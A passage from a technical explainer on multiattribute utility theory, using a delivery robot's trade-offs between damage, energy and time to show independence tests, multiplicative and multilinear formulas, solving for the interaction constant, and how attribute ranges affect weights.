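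The evidence on utility independence is more mixed. Von Winterfeldt asked people which sure amount of petrol was as good as a coin toss for 16 gallons or nothing. He then added the same amount of beef to both options and asked which they preferred. If utility independence held, the options would still be equally good. With 5 or 10 pounds of beef, 75 to 81 per cent of answers favoured the sure amount, but so did 80 per cent with no beef, although the participants had already called those two options equal. Most of this preference therefore came from the way people name a matching amount. The preference grew when he added more of the other good, but the growth was statistically significant only when beef was the prize at stake and petrol the fixed extra. An analyst can guard against this matching effect by asking the operator to choose between the gamble and various sure times, some above and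 some below the first answer.

Medical researchers have tested utility independence because it underlies the quality-adjusted life year, a measure that gives a year in poor health less weight than a year in good health. The condition requires that a person's choices between gambles on length of life not depend on the state of health in which they would live those years. Most of the medical patients in the experiment described in *A Multiplicative Model of the Utility of Survival Duration and Health Quality* satisfied it. In *The Validity of QALYs*, Bleichrodt and Johannesson tested 172 students in Stockholm and Rotterdam, and only 23 (13 per cent) satisfied it exactly. The upper estimate rose to 130 (76 per cent) when they allowed for imprecise answers to unfamiliar questions, so the pass rate depends heavily on how much imprecision the researcher tolerates.

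Direct tests may also be too lenient. Bleichrodt and colleagues argue that people who see the same fixed level in both options tend to ignore it to make the question easier. An operator might cross out "10,000 euros" from both options without considering whether it matters. The answer would then support utility independence only because the operator had simplified the question.

They propose a test that makes this harder, which for the robot could work as follows:

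1. On heads, the robot has no damage and takes 10 minutes. On tails, it has 5,000 euros of damage and takes 70 minutes.
2. The analyst worsens the time on heads to 20 minutes and asks what time on tails would make up for it. Suppose the operator says 62 minutes.
3. Starting from 62 minutes on tails, the analyst makes the same change on heads, and the operator says 53. The steps from 70 to 62 and from 62 to 53 are then equally large in utility, because each makes up for the same loss on heads.
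4. The analyst repeats the procedure with 10,000 euros of damage on tails, adjusting the times on heads until the first step again runs from 70 to 62.

If time is utility independent of damage, the next step must again end at 53. The damage differs between heads and tails, so the operator can't cross it out. Filko, in a thesis supervised by Bleichrodt, also used tests that remain valid when people depart from expected utility. The results supported quality-adjusted life years for groups but were less convincing for individuals. The individual results matter here because the robot follows one operator's preferences, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel out across people.

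### What to do when a test fails

When a test fails, the analyst should ask the operator why. If the sure time moves from 45 to 46 minutes and the operator can't explain the change, the change is probably imprecision. If the operator gives a reason, the list of attributes may be incomplete.

A deadline is a common reason for additive independence to fail. Suppose the samples spoil after 50 minutes. The deadline alone breaks none of the conditions, since it may only make the utility of time drop sharply. But suppose a serious collision also destroys the samples. Toss A then loses them half the time, when the robot is both wrecked and late, while Toss B loses them every time, either to lateness or to the collision. An operator who cares about the samples will prefer A, so additive independence fails.

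Utility independence can fail for the same reason. If the robot is undamaged, taking 50 minutes saves the samples but taking 51 does not, so the sure time that the operator finds as good as a gamble on 10 or 70 minutes may be exactly the 50-minute deadline. If the robot is wrecked, the samples are already lost, and that sure time may drop to 45 minutes. The best remedy is to redefine the attributes. The operator can make the loss of samples a separate attribute, so that time covers only the researchers' wait and damage covers only the repair bill. The analyst then has to repeat the tests on the new list.

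A battery threshold causes a similar problem. Suppose the next run needs 200 of the battery's 500 watt-hours, so the robot must recharge if it uses more than 300. There is time to recharge after a 10-minute run but not after a 70-minute run, when using more than 300 watt-hours means cancelling the next run. After the quick run, the operator might consider a sure 320 watt-hours as good as a 50-50 chance of 100 or 500. After the slow run, using 320 watt-hours would mean cancelling, while the gamble would leave an even chance of going ahead, so the sure figure would have to be lower for the operator to consider it as good as the gamble.

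In this case the analyst could add an attribute for a cancelled run, or group energy and time into one. Keeney's definition of utility independence also covers groups, so the operator could score combinations of energy and time, treating each combination as a single level. Energy and time would no longer have to be independent of each other, but the group and damage still would. Grouping also requires the operator to answer more questions. With ten levels of each attribute, the group has 100 combinations, and 98 of them need a score. Damage adds 8 more, for a total of 106 before the scaling constants, compared with 24 for three separate attributes and 998 for whole outcomes.

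Bacchus and Grove describe a partial form of separation called conditional additive independence. For example, damage and energy might be additively independent whenever time is fixed, even if both interact with time. Utility is then the sum of one score for each combination of damage and time and another for each combination of energy and time. With ten levels of each attribute, this requires two tables of 100 entries instead of one table of 1,000.

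The analyst can also shorten an attribute's range. If technicians could always bring in a stranded robot within 50 minutes, the time scale could stop there, and no run would miss the deadline. The conditions would then have to hold only between 10 and 50 minutes. But this is legitimate only if longer runs can't happen. If a stranded robot may still take 70 minutes to arrive, cutting the scale at 50 would exclude the outcomes that made the test fail.

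## From independence conditions to a formula

Each independence condition leads to its own formula. The proofs take a few lines with two attributes, so the ones below use damage and time and hold energy constant at 100 watt-hours.

Let u(d, t) be the utility of a run with damage d and time t. The best run (0 euros, 10 minutes) has utility 1 and the worst (10,000 euros, 70 minutes) has utility 0. The scaling constant k₁ is the utility of a 70-minute run with no damage, and k₂ is the utility of a 10-minute run with 10,000 euros of damage. The single-attribute utilities, u₁ for damage and u₂ for time, each go from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best.

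### Additive independence gives a sum

Consider two coin tosses. The first gives some run (d, t) on heads and the worst run on tails. The second gives damage d with 70 minutes on heads, and 10,000 euros of damage with time t on tails. Each level of damage and each level of time is equally likely in both tosses, so under additive independence the operator is indifferent between them. Their expected utilities are therefore equal:

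½u(d, t) + ½u(10,000, 70) = ½u(d, 70) + ½u(10,000, t)

The worst run has utility 0, so doubling both sides leaves

u(d, t) = u(d, 70) + u(10,000, t).

The first term on the right depends only on damage and goes from 0 to k₁, so it equals k₁u₁. The second depends only on time and equals k₂u₂. The utility function is therefore

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂,

and because the best run has utility 1, k₁ + k₂ = 1. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, give this proof.

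A utility function that is a sum also implies additive independence. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so an operator with this utility function cares only about the separate probabilities for damage and for time. With more than two attributes, additive independence still gives a sum, which has one term per attribute and scaling constants that add up to 1.

### Mutual utility independence adds a product term

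Now suppose the operator meets only the weaker condition, that damage and time are each utility independent of the other. The table gives an example. It is the same as the earlier table of another operator's utilities, except that 5,000 euros of damage on a 10-minute run has a utility of 0.6 instead of 0.8.

| Damage | 10 minutes | 70 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 euros | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 5,000 euros | 0.6 | 0.3 |
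| 10,000 euros | 0.2 | 0 |

With this change, 5,000 euros is halfway between the extremes on both the quick and slow runs, so damage is now also utility independent of time. The constants are k₁ = 0.6 and k₂ = 0.2. The formula follows in three steps.

1. Any time t is as good as some gamble between 10 and 70 minutes. The chance of 10 minutes in that gamble is u₂, and utility independence makes it the same at every level of damage. So u(d, t) = u₂ × u(d, 10) + (1 − u₂) × u(d, 70).
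2. The same reasoning applies to damage. On a 70-minute run, utility goes from 0 to k₁ as damage improves, so u(d, 70) = k₁u₁. On a 10-minute run it goes from k₂ to 1, so u(d, 10) = k₂ + (1 − k₂)u₁.
3. Putting these two expressions into step 1 and collecting terms gives

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

Step 1 means that the utility curves for time at different levels of damage are positive linear transformations of one another. An analyst can turn any of them into any other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. In the table, the curve goes from 0.6 to 1 with no damage and from 0 to 0.2 with 10,000 euros of damage, but a 45-minute run is halfway up both.

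For this operator the formula is 0.6u₁ + 0.2u₂ + 0.2u₁u₂. A 45-minute run with 5,000 euros of damage has u₁ = u₂ = 0.5, so its utility is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45.

Step 2 fails for the earlier table, where only time was utility independent. The formula would give 0.6 for a 10-minute run with 5,000 euros of damage, but that operator's utility was 0.8. Step 1 still holds, and Panchal's lecture notes use it as the formula for independence in one direction. This formula requires three curves instead of two: one for time, and one for damage at each end of the time scale.

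Keeney reached the two-attribute formula in 1971 by another route, which shows where the interaction constant K comes from. Because damage is utility independent of time, the damage curve at time t is some multiple a(t) of the damage curve at 70 minutes, plus a constant. Likewise, the time curve at damage d is some multiple b(d) of the time curve at 10,000 euros, plus a constant. Both descriptions must give the same u(d, t), and setting them equal leads to

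(a(t) − 1) / u(10,000, t) = (b(d) − 1) / u(d, 70).

The left side depends only on time and the right side only on damage, so neither can vary. Both equal a constant, K, and the utility function becomes

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + Kk₁k₂u₁u₂.

Comparing this with step 3 shows that K = (1 − k₁ − k₂)/(k₁k₂), which is 0.2/0.12, or about 1.67, in the example. Multiplying the equation by K and adding 1 turns it into a product:

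1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂).

Keeney's first proof assumed smooth, rising curves. He then restated the condition in terms of the curves themselves, which removed that restriction and let an "attribute" be a group of attributes.

### Mutual utility independence does not justify a sum

Hansson and Mayer (2013), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, apply multiattribute utility to search algorithms, whose users care about computing time as well as solution length. They say that an additive function is appropriate if the attributes are mutually utility independent, and that a multiplicative or multilinear one may be needed otherwise. This is mistaken, because mutual utility independence allows an additive function but does not guarantee one, and the multiplicative form requires the same condition.

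For the operator in the last table, damage and time are mutually utility independent, but utility is not a sum of a damage term and a time term. A sum would give the same expected utility to an even chance of the best or worst run and an even chance of the two mixed runs, each with one attribute at its best and the other at its worst. The operator's expected utility is 0.5 for the first gamble and (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4 for the second.

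Abdellaoui and Gonzales state that mutual utility independence is not sufficient for a sum, and they prove that the single comparison of coin tosses described earlier is enough to decide whether the formula is a sum. If the operator is indifferent between the two tosses, cancelling the common terms shows that the product of K, the difference in damage utility and the difference in time utility is zero. If neither difference is zero for the operator, K must be 0.

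Shoham (2013), in *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks*, explains the difference between the conditions by calling utility independence qualitative and additive independence arithmetic. In the earlier example, health alone had a utility of 2, wealth alone 1 and both together 5. Shoham points out that lowering the joint utility from 5 to 3 makes the two attributes additively independent, because 3 = 2 + 1. They would remain utility independent at any joint utility above 2.

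Using a sum by mistake can change a decision. To make the constants 0.6 and 0.2 add up to 1, an analyst might rescale them to 0.75 and 0.25. The sum then gives a guaranteed 45-minute run with 5,000 euros of damage a utility of 0.50. This is higher than the 0.48 for a gamble with a 48 per cent chance of the best run and a 52 per cent chance of the worst. But the operator's actual utility for the guaranteed run is 0.45, so the robot should take the gamble.

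The terminology may have contributed to the confusion. In 1971 Keeney called attributes mutually utility independent if each one was utility independent of all the others, while the later definition requires every subset of the attributes to be utility independent of the rest. Hansson and Mayer describe testing attributes one at a time, and Abbas and Cadenbach also explain the condition that way, though they correctly link it to the multiplicative form. The two definitions are equivalent for two attributes but not for three, and neither implies an additive utility function. The mistake does not undermine Hansson and Mayer's main argument, that proving a solution optimal uses up computing time the user values, because that argument requires only that computing time matter.

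### Three or more attributes

For any number of mutually utility independent attributes, the formula is

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ).

Each scaling constant is now the utility of an outcome with one attribute at its best level and all the others at their worst. With energy as the robot's third attribute, the formula follows from applying the two-attribute result twice. First treat time and energy as a single attribute and separate it from damage:

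1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kg),

where g is the utility of the time and energy levels when damage is at its worst. Time and energy are also utility independent of each other, so 1 + Kg splits into (1 + Kk₂u₂)(1 + Kk₃u₃).

The second split must use the same constant, K, as the first. Suppose the analyst instead separates time from the other two attributes first. When energy is at its worst, this new formula and the original both describe damage and time, so they must have the same K. When damage is at its worst, the new formula describes time and energy, so K is the same there too.

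Multiplying out the three-attribute formula gives

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + K(k₁k₂u₁u₂ + k₁k₃u₁u₃ + k₂k₃u₂u₃) + K²k₁k₂k₃u₁u₂u₃.

When K = 0, the interaction terms disappear and only the sum remains. The product has to be multiplied out first to show this, because setting K = 0 in it directly just gives 1 = 1. The scaling constants determine K, because the best outcome must have utility 1, which requires 1 + K = (1 + Kk₁)(1 + Kk₂)(1 + Kk₃).

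The formula with K other than 0 works only if the scales have limits. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (Fishburn and Keeney, 1975) studies a looser condition that leads to additive, multiplicative and "quasi-additive" forms, and shows that if utility has no upper or lower limit, either the form is additive or preferences over some attribute reverse. In the two-attribute formula, for example, improving time raises utility in proportion to 1 + Kk₁u₁. If u₁ could take any value, this factor would be negative for some values, and the operator would then prefer a later delivery. The robot's scales have limits, so this problem does not arise.

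### The pure product

A simpler formula multiplies the single-attribute utilities and leaves out the constants. For two attributes, this gives u = u₁u₂, which is the case k₁ = k₂ = 0. The utility is then 0 whenever either attribute is at its worst, so a 70-minute run with no damage has the same utility as a 70-minute run that wrecks the robot.

The pure product is a limiting case of the multiplicative form, approached as k₁ and k₂ shrink towards 0 and K grows without bound. When both are 0, utility independence strictly speaking fails, because an operator who knows that the run will take 70 minutes doesn't care about damage, but would care about it on a quicker run.

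This makes the limits of the scales especially important. If the time scale ended at 80 minutes instead of 70, a 70-minute run would have a positive time score, and damage would then matter on that run. The analyst's choice of limits would change the operator's apparent preferences. A pure product suits attributes that are each useless without the others. The robot's attributes don't fit that description, because an undamaged robot is still valuable after a late delivery.

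In the earlier example from Panchal, by contrast, utility is the product of two attribute levels that never reach zero, since each runs from 1 to 10. After rescaling to run from 0 to 1, each scaling constant is 1/11 and K is 99, so this is an ordinary multiplicative function.

Multiplying scores can also make a plan worse overall even though its average score is higher on every attribute. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, give an example that can be adapted to the robot. Plan 1 has an even chance of a run that scores 1 for damage and 0 for time, or the reverse. Plan 2 has a one-in-four chance of each of these runs, and otherwise produces a run that scores 1/3 on both attributes. The average score for each attribute is 1/2 under plan 1 and 5/12 under plan 2, but the average product is 0 under plan 1 and 1/18 under plan 2,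 so plan 2 is better.

Ha and Haddawy prove that this can't happen with a sum. It also can't happen when each attribute is utility independent of the rest and the levels of the attributes are statistically independent within each plan. The second result doesn't apply to the robot, because a collision on the short route increases damage, energy use and time together.

### The multilinear form and the number of constants

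If each attribute is utility independent of the rest but some groups of attributes are not, the product formula no longer follows. What remains is the multilinear form, which for three attributes is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + k₁₂u₁u₂ + k₁₃u₁u₃ + k₂₃u₂u₃ + k₁₂₃u₁u₂u₃.

The multilinear formula has the same terms as the expanded multiplicative formula, but each interaction has its own constant, so different pairs of attributes can interact in opposite ways. For example, lateness might matter less to an operator after a crash, because the samples are already lost, but more after heavy energy use, because the robot still has to recharge before its next run. The multiplicative form can't represent both effects, because a single K sets the direction of the interaction for every pair.

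This flexibility requires many more constants. Keeney showed that the whole function follows from the single-attribute curves and the utilities of the "corner" outcomes, in which each attribute is at its best or worst level. With n attributes there are 2ⁿ corners, and the scale fixes the utilities of two of them at 0 and 1. The table shows how many constants the operator must supply for each form, in addition to one curve per attribute.

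| Form | Condition | Constants | 2 attributes | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Additive independence | n − 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Multiplicative | Mutual utility independence | n | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Multilinear | Each attribute utility independent of the rest | 2ⁿ − 2 | 2 | 6 | 62 | 1,022 |

With two attributes, the multiplicative and multilinear forms are the same. With six, as in the Mexico City airport study, the multilinear form requires 62 constants, while the multiplicative form requires 6. Abdellaoui and Gonzales report that Keeney and Raiffa and others suggest using only the additive and multiplicative forms for four or more attributes. This keeps the number of questions manageable, but the extra conditions those forms require may still not hold. The robot has only three attributes, so an operator whose pairs of attributes fail the tests could reasonably use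 the multilinear form and answer six questions instead of three.

### When independence holds only in part

Mutual utility independence can be established without checking every condition in its definition. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, considers two groups that share some attributes, where neither group contains the other. If each group is utility independent of everything outside it, so are their overlap, their union and the parts that belong to only one of them. For the robot, two conditions are therefore enough: damage and energy together are utility independent of time, and energy and time together are utility independent of damage. However, each condition involves gambles on two attributes at once, which are harder to judge than the trade-offs and single-attribute gambles described earlier.

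The result also helps when one attribute doesn't meet the independence conditions. Suppose the robot carries nine samples and the operator adds the number lost as a fourth attribute. If the same two groups are each utility independent of everything else, including lost samples, then damage, energy and time combine into a single score v by the multiplicative or additive formula. The full utility function is f(s) + g(s)v, where s is the number of samples lost and g is positive. Since s has ten possible values, f and g require 20 numbers, and the choice of scale fixes two of them.

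Generalised additive independence is a different kind of partial independence. It divides the attributes into groups that may overlap, and the operator must be indifferent between any two lotteries that give each group the same joint probabilities. Bacchus and Grove prove that this holds exactly when utility is a sum with one term per group. For the robot, the function might be

u = f(damage, time) + g(energy, time).

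This is the case described earlier, in which damage and energy are additively independent once time is fixed. Generalised additive independence also allows a third term for damage and energy together, which would add a third table of 100 entries.

A sum of overlapping terms can represent preferences that the simpler forms rule out. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) gives the example of wine and a main course, where the better wine may depend on the dish, in which case even preferential independence fails. But the paper assumes that preferences over single attributes do not reverse in this way, on the grounds that this holds in most decision problems.

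The numbers are hard to obtain. In the formula above, an analyst could add 0.1 to every 70-minute entry in f and subtract 0.1 from every 70-minute entry in g without changing any utility, so an individual entry has no meaning that an operator could judge. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) identifies the meaning of the separate terms as the key difference between assessing this kind of function and assessing an ordinary sum.

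One solution, from *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012), is to write the function in terms of the utilities of complete outcomes. Using the worst levels as a reference, the robot's function becomes

u(d, e, t) = u(d, 500, t) + u(10,000, e, t) − u(10,000, 500, t),

where e is energy. Each term on the right is now the utility of a particular run, so the operator can find it with an equivalence question.

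Bacchus and Grove's method uses a graph to find suitable groups. Each attribute is a point, and a line connects two attributes if the operator cares how they vary together when all the others are fixed. Utility is then a sum with one term for each group of attributes that are all connected to one another and to which no other attribute can be added. If lines connect damage to time and energy to time, but not damage to energy, the graph gives the two-term formula above. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) points out that the method can build a complete formula from conditions on pairs of overlapping groups.

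The method can miss some simple functions. If utility is the sum of three terms, one for each pair of the robot's attributes, the graph generally connects all three attributes, which leads to a single table of 1,000 entries. Bacchus and Grove use this example to show why generalised additive independence is more powerful, although they doubt that people could discover it directly. The multiplicative form has the same problem when K is not 0, because every pair of attributes is then connected in the graph even though the formula needs few constants.

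Sums over groups of attributes also make planning easier. To calculate expected utility from f(damage, time) + g(energy, time), the robot needs only the joint probabilities of damage and time, and those of energy and time. If f and g were multiplied instead, it would generally need the joint probabilities of all three attributes.

### Engineering design and the two simple forms

In their 2018 review, Abbas and Cadenbach found that engineering design relied almost exclusively on the weighted sum and the multiplicative form. As examples, they cite eight analyses that use the sum and ten that use the multiplicative form. They also found that designers largely overlooked the restrictions these forms impose. Those who mentioned the restrictions tended to blame utility theory for them, although its axioms require neither form.

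Abbas and Cadenbach recommend the method covered earlier, which builds the utility function from a value function. Their main example is a company that machines parts with an expensive cutting tool. The value of a part depends on manufacturing time and the tool's cost and working life. They assume the company is moderately cautious and find the probability that makes it indifferent between a sure result and a gamble. Utility independence would require this probability to stay the same when the tool's life or cost changed. But with a tool life of 1.5 hours, this would mean treating 615 dollars and 515 dollars as equally good. Utility independence therefore fails, and a multiplicative function would give the wrong trade-offs.

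The two approaches sometimes agree. Suppose the operator could price damage, time and energy in euros as c₁, c₂ and c₃, and the total cost C were their sum. If the operator's aversion to risk did not depend on C, utility would have the form −exp(γC), where γ measures that aversion. This function is multiplicative, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. If the operator had no aversion to risk, minimising the average of C would be enough, and the utility function would be a sum.

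Abbas and Cadenbach also object to design researcher Deborah Thurston's view that independence conditions concern preferences, not the physical design. Their objection is convincing for tool life and cutting time, which matter to the company only because they affect money. But under Abbas and Cadenbach's own rule, the utility function should leave out such indirect attributes. The robot's operator cares about damage, energy and time for their own sake, so Thurston's view is correct here.

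A value function would still give the operator more freedom, because the trade-offs could take any shape. But unless value itself has a simple formula, the operator would again have too many questions to answer, because they must compare large numbers of complete outcomes. A company that knows how its machines turn inputs into profit can calculate the value of each outcome from its own model. The robot's operator has no such model for the worth of an earlier delivery or a saved watt-hour, and would have to set the trade-offs by judgment.

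## Assessing the curves and the constants

Once an operator's preferences pass the tests for the multiplicative form, the analyst needs a curve and a scaling constant for each attribute, plus the interaction constant K, which is calculated from the scaling constants. Suppose the robot gets a new operator, whose preferences differ from those of the operator who gave the long route a utility of 0.90 and the collision 0.30.

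### Drawing the curves

The analyst starts with time, holding damage and energy fixed. As in the test for utility independence, the operator considers a sure 45 minutes as good as a 50-50 chance of 10 or 70 minutes, so 45 minutes has a utility of 0.5. The analyst then asks the same kind of question about the ranges on either side of 45 minutes. The operator considers a sure 29 minutes as good as a 50-50 chance of 10 or 45, so 29 minutes has a utility of 0.75, and a sure 58 minutes as good as a 50-50 chance of 45 or 70, so 58 minutes has a utility of 0.25. The analyst completes the table by asking the same questions about damage and energy.

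| Single-attribute utility | Damage (euros) | Energy (watt-hours) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 3,400 | 200 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 6,000 | 300 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 8,200 | 400 | 58 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 500 | 70 |

The operator is risk-averse on damage and time, accepting a sure result worse than a gamble's average to avoid the gamble. The operator is risk-neutral on energy, so the energy curve is a straight line.

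An analyst who is willing to assume a shape for the curve needs fewer answers. Panchal's lecture notes give an example from Keeney and Raiffa about a fire department, where the attribute is the time a ladder truck takes to arrive. The decision maker considers a sure 4.5 minutes as good as a 50-50 chance of 1 or 7. Together with the two ends of the scale, this one answer determines an exponential curve. For the robot, the 45-minute answer alone gives

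u₂ = 2.03(1 − e^(−0.0113(70 − t))),

where t is the time in minutes. This curve predicts 29 and 58 minutes for the other two questions, so the operator's answers support the assumed shape. It gives a 40-minute run a time utility of 0.58. A similar curve for damage gives 8,000 euros a utility of 0.27.

The analyst's wording can change the shape of the curve. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, tested this with 320 people, using a method that asks for the midpoint in value between two sure levels. The analyst's suggested starting point shifted people's curves and the overall scores of the alternatives. Leaving out the suggestion or offering an opposing one reduced the effect. The experiment did not involve gambles, but questions about gambles carry a similar risk. An analyst who begins with "Would 40 minutes be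 about right?" may get an answer too close to 40, and the operator will then appear less averse to risk than they are.

### Ranking the swings and fixing the constants

The curves do not show how much one attribute matters compared with another. To find out, the analyst describes the worst possible run, with 10,000 euros of damage, 500 watt-hours and 70 minutes, and asks which attribute the operator would most like to move to its best level. The operator chooses damage, then time, then energy. Each attribute's scaling constant is the utility of the worst run with only that attribute moved to its best level, so k₁ for damage must be larger than k₂ for time, and k₂ larger than k₃ for energy.

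The operator then sets each constant by answering an equivalence question, which asks for a probability. If a guaranteed run with no damage, 500 watt-hours and 70 minutes seems to the operator as good as a 0.5 chance of the best possible run and a 0.5 chance of the worst, then k₁ = 0.5. If the operator's answer is 0.2 for a 10-minute run with damage and energy use at their worst, then k₂ = 0.2, and if it is 0.1 for a 100-watt-hour run with damage and time at their worst, then k₃ = 0.1.

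This question is easy to reverse by mistake. In Ha and Haddawy's printed version, the sure outcome has one attribute at its worst level and all the others at their best. If utility is a sum, the answer to that version is 1 − kᵢ instead of kᵢ.

Many analysts use points instead of probabilities. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) describes this "swing weighting" method, in which the most valuable swing gets 100 points and the decision maker rates the others against it. The robot's operator might give damage 100 points, time 40 and energy 20. Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. These weights have the right ratios, but because they add up to 1, K must be 0. The analyst has therefore ruled out any interaction between the attributes without asking the operator about it. To use points with the multiplicative form, the analyst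 must still ask at least one probability question to set the overall size of the constants.

Comparing two runs with certain outcomes provides a check on the earlier answers. Both runs use 500 watt-hours. One takes 10 minutes and causes 10,000 euros of damage, and the other takes 70 minutes. The operator says how much damage on the slow run would make the two equally good. As Ha and Haddawy explain, the answer gives the ratio of the two constants, because k₁u₁ for the slow run must equal k₂u₂ for the fast one. With k₁ = 0.5 and k₂ = 0.2, u₁ must be 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which corresponds to about 6,900 euros. If the operator says 6,000, where u₁ is 0.5, the ratio of k₂ to k₁ is 0.5 instead of 0.4, and at least one earlier answer has to change.

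In the fire department example, the analyst gets both constants from trade-offs between certain outcomes. The decision maker considers arrival times of 3 and 8 minutes for the first and second ladder trucks as good as 4 and 5.7 minutes, and 2 and 6 minutes as good as 3 and 4.2. Setting the utilities equal within each pair gives two equations, which yield constants of 0.66 and 0.19. Panchal's scale runs down from 0 to −1, so these constants measure losses from the best outcome. This approach requires no further questions about gambles, but the analyst has to infer the interaction from small changes in the trade-offs, so careless answers can distort the estimate.

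### Solving for K

The best possible run must have a utility of 1, so the new operator's constants require

1 + K = (1 + 0.5K)(1 + 0.2K)(1 + 0.1K).

The right side multiplies out to 1 + 0.8K + 0.17K² + 0.01K³. K = 0 always solves the equation, whatever the constants, so the analyst sets that solution aside. Subtracting 1 + K from both sides and dividing by K leaves

0.01K² + 0.17K − 0.2 = 0,

which has the solutions 1.10 and −18.10. The analyst keeps 1.10. With K = −18.10, an undamaged 10-minute run that used 500 watt-hours would have a utility of 0.5 + 0.2 − 18.10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = −1.11. That is lower than the utility of the worst possible run, although this run is better on damage and time and no worse on energy.

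Suppose another operator's constants are 0.6 for damage, 0.3 for time and 0.2 for energy, which add up to 1.1. The same steps give

0.036K² + 0.36K + 0.1 = 0,

with the solutions −0.29 and −9.71. The analyst keeps −0.29, because −9.71 would give the same fast, undamaged run a utility of −0.85.

The correct value of K is the non-zero solution above −1. As explained earlier, factors such as 1 + Kk₁u₁ must stay positive, or the operator would sometimes prefer a slower run. The product of all three factors at the best levels is 1 + K, so 1 + K must also be positive.

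Only one non-zero solution can meet this requirement. Above −1, the right side of the equation minus the left is a curve that bends upwards, so it crosses zero at most twice, and one crossing is at K = 0. The other crossing is at a positive K if the constants sum to less than 1, and between −1 and 0 if they sum to more than 1. If they sum to exactly 1, the two crossings merge at K = 0 and utility is a sum. With more attributes the equation has a higher degree, but a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

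The analyst can now score whole runs and compare the results with the operator's direct judgments. For the long route, u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0.58 and u₃ = 0.5, so the new operator's formula gives a utility of 0.77. It gives the collision 0.37. If the operator, asked about the long route directly, names a probability near 0.77, the answer is consistent with the formula. If the operator says 0.90, the analyst returns to the earlier questions. For this operator, the two routes tie when the chance of collision is about 36 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the first operator.

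### Why a weight needs a range

Scaling constants depend on the limits of the scales. Suppose the technicians become so quick that no run takes more than 40 minutes, and the analyst shortens the time scale from 10–70 minutes to 10–40. The operator's preferences stay the same, but the worst possible run now takes 40 minutes. On the old scale its utility was 0.2 × 0.58, or about 0.117. The analyst subtracts 0.117 from every utility and divides the result by 0.883, so that the worst run has a utility of 0 and the best run stays at 1.

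| Constant | Time scale 10–70 minutes | Time scale 10–40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Damage (k₁) | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Time (k₂) | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Energy (k₃) | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Interaction (K) | 1.10 | 0.86 |

The constant for time falls by more than half, because this operator minds the later minutes more than the earlier ones. It is now lower than the constant for energy, so "time matters twice as much as energy" was true only when comparing a 60-minute swing with a 400 watt-hour swing.

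If the analyst shortened the scale but kept the old constants, the ratio of time's constant to damage's would be 0.4 when it should be about 0.15. The robot would then accept far too much damage to save a few minutes.

### How well people adjust their weights

Experiments show that people adjust their weights too little when ranges change, and some don't adjust them at all. When Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked college students to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for liquefied natural gas plants, the range had a negligible effect on the weights, according to Monat's review of this research. Monat also describes six experiments that Beattie and Baron published in 1991. The range affected the weights in only one of them, which used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that the participants could not relate to anything they knew.

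Von Nitzsch and Weber measured the shortfall in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*. Their index is 1 if people adjust a weight fully to a new range and 0 if they don't adjust it at all. Monat reports that their results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. The bias was smaller when they derived the weights by regression than when people stated the ratios directly.

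The wording of the question makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. According to Monat, the range sensitivity index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 when they rated swings, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they made trade-offs. The drawback of trade-offs was that they gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did.

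Monat shows that adjusting weights only partially for the ranges of the scales can still lead to a bad choice. A buyer gives price an importance weight of 0.7 and compares three cars that cost 15,900, 16,000 and 16,100 dollars. The most expensive car is the best on fuel economy, performance and style. If the price scale runs only from 15,900 to 16,100, the cheapest car beats the most expensive by 7.0 points to 3.0. Full adjustment reduces the weight on price to 0.18, and the most expensive car wins. With an adjustment of 0.62 on the index, price keeps a weight of 0.51 and the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 points to 4.94.

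Monat proposes combining ordinary importance weights with wider "global" scales, which run from a price the buyer would call terrible to one they would call excellent. He tested this on 42 graduate students and staff, using three similar cars priced between 22,900 and 23,100 dollars. With global scales, the best-equipped car scored highest and the cheapest scored lowest for everyone. With narrow scales and swing weights, the best-equipped car still scored highest for 98 per cent of participants, but the cheapest car scored above the middle one for six people. Two-thirds of the participants preferred giving importance weights.

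This is weaker support for importance weights than it seems. Monat designed the experiments around cases in which narrow scales were likely to fail. His "ideal" answer also assumes that one extra mile per gallon and one extra point for style are worth 100 dollars, and a careful buyer could disagree. With global scales, the effect of a weight still depends on the range. The participants' "terrible" prices varied from 22,000 to 60,000 dollars. Suppose two buyers give price the same weight and both consider 18,000 dollars excellent, but one calls 31,000 terrible and the other 60,000. A saving of 1,000 dollars then counts more than three times as much for the first buyer.

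Wide scales are still a good idea. The robot's scales cover everything that can happen on a run, so adding a third route to the comparison doesn't change their limits. But the operator should set the weights by judging swings or gambles with those limits stated, never by answering "How important is time?"

### Attributes that gain weight when split

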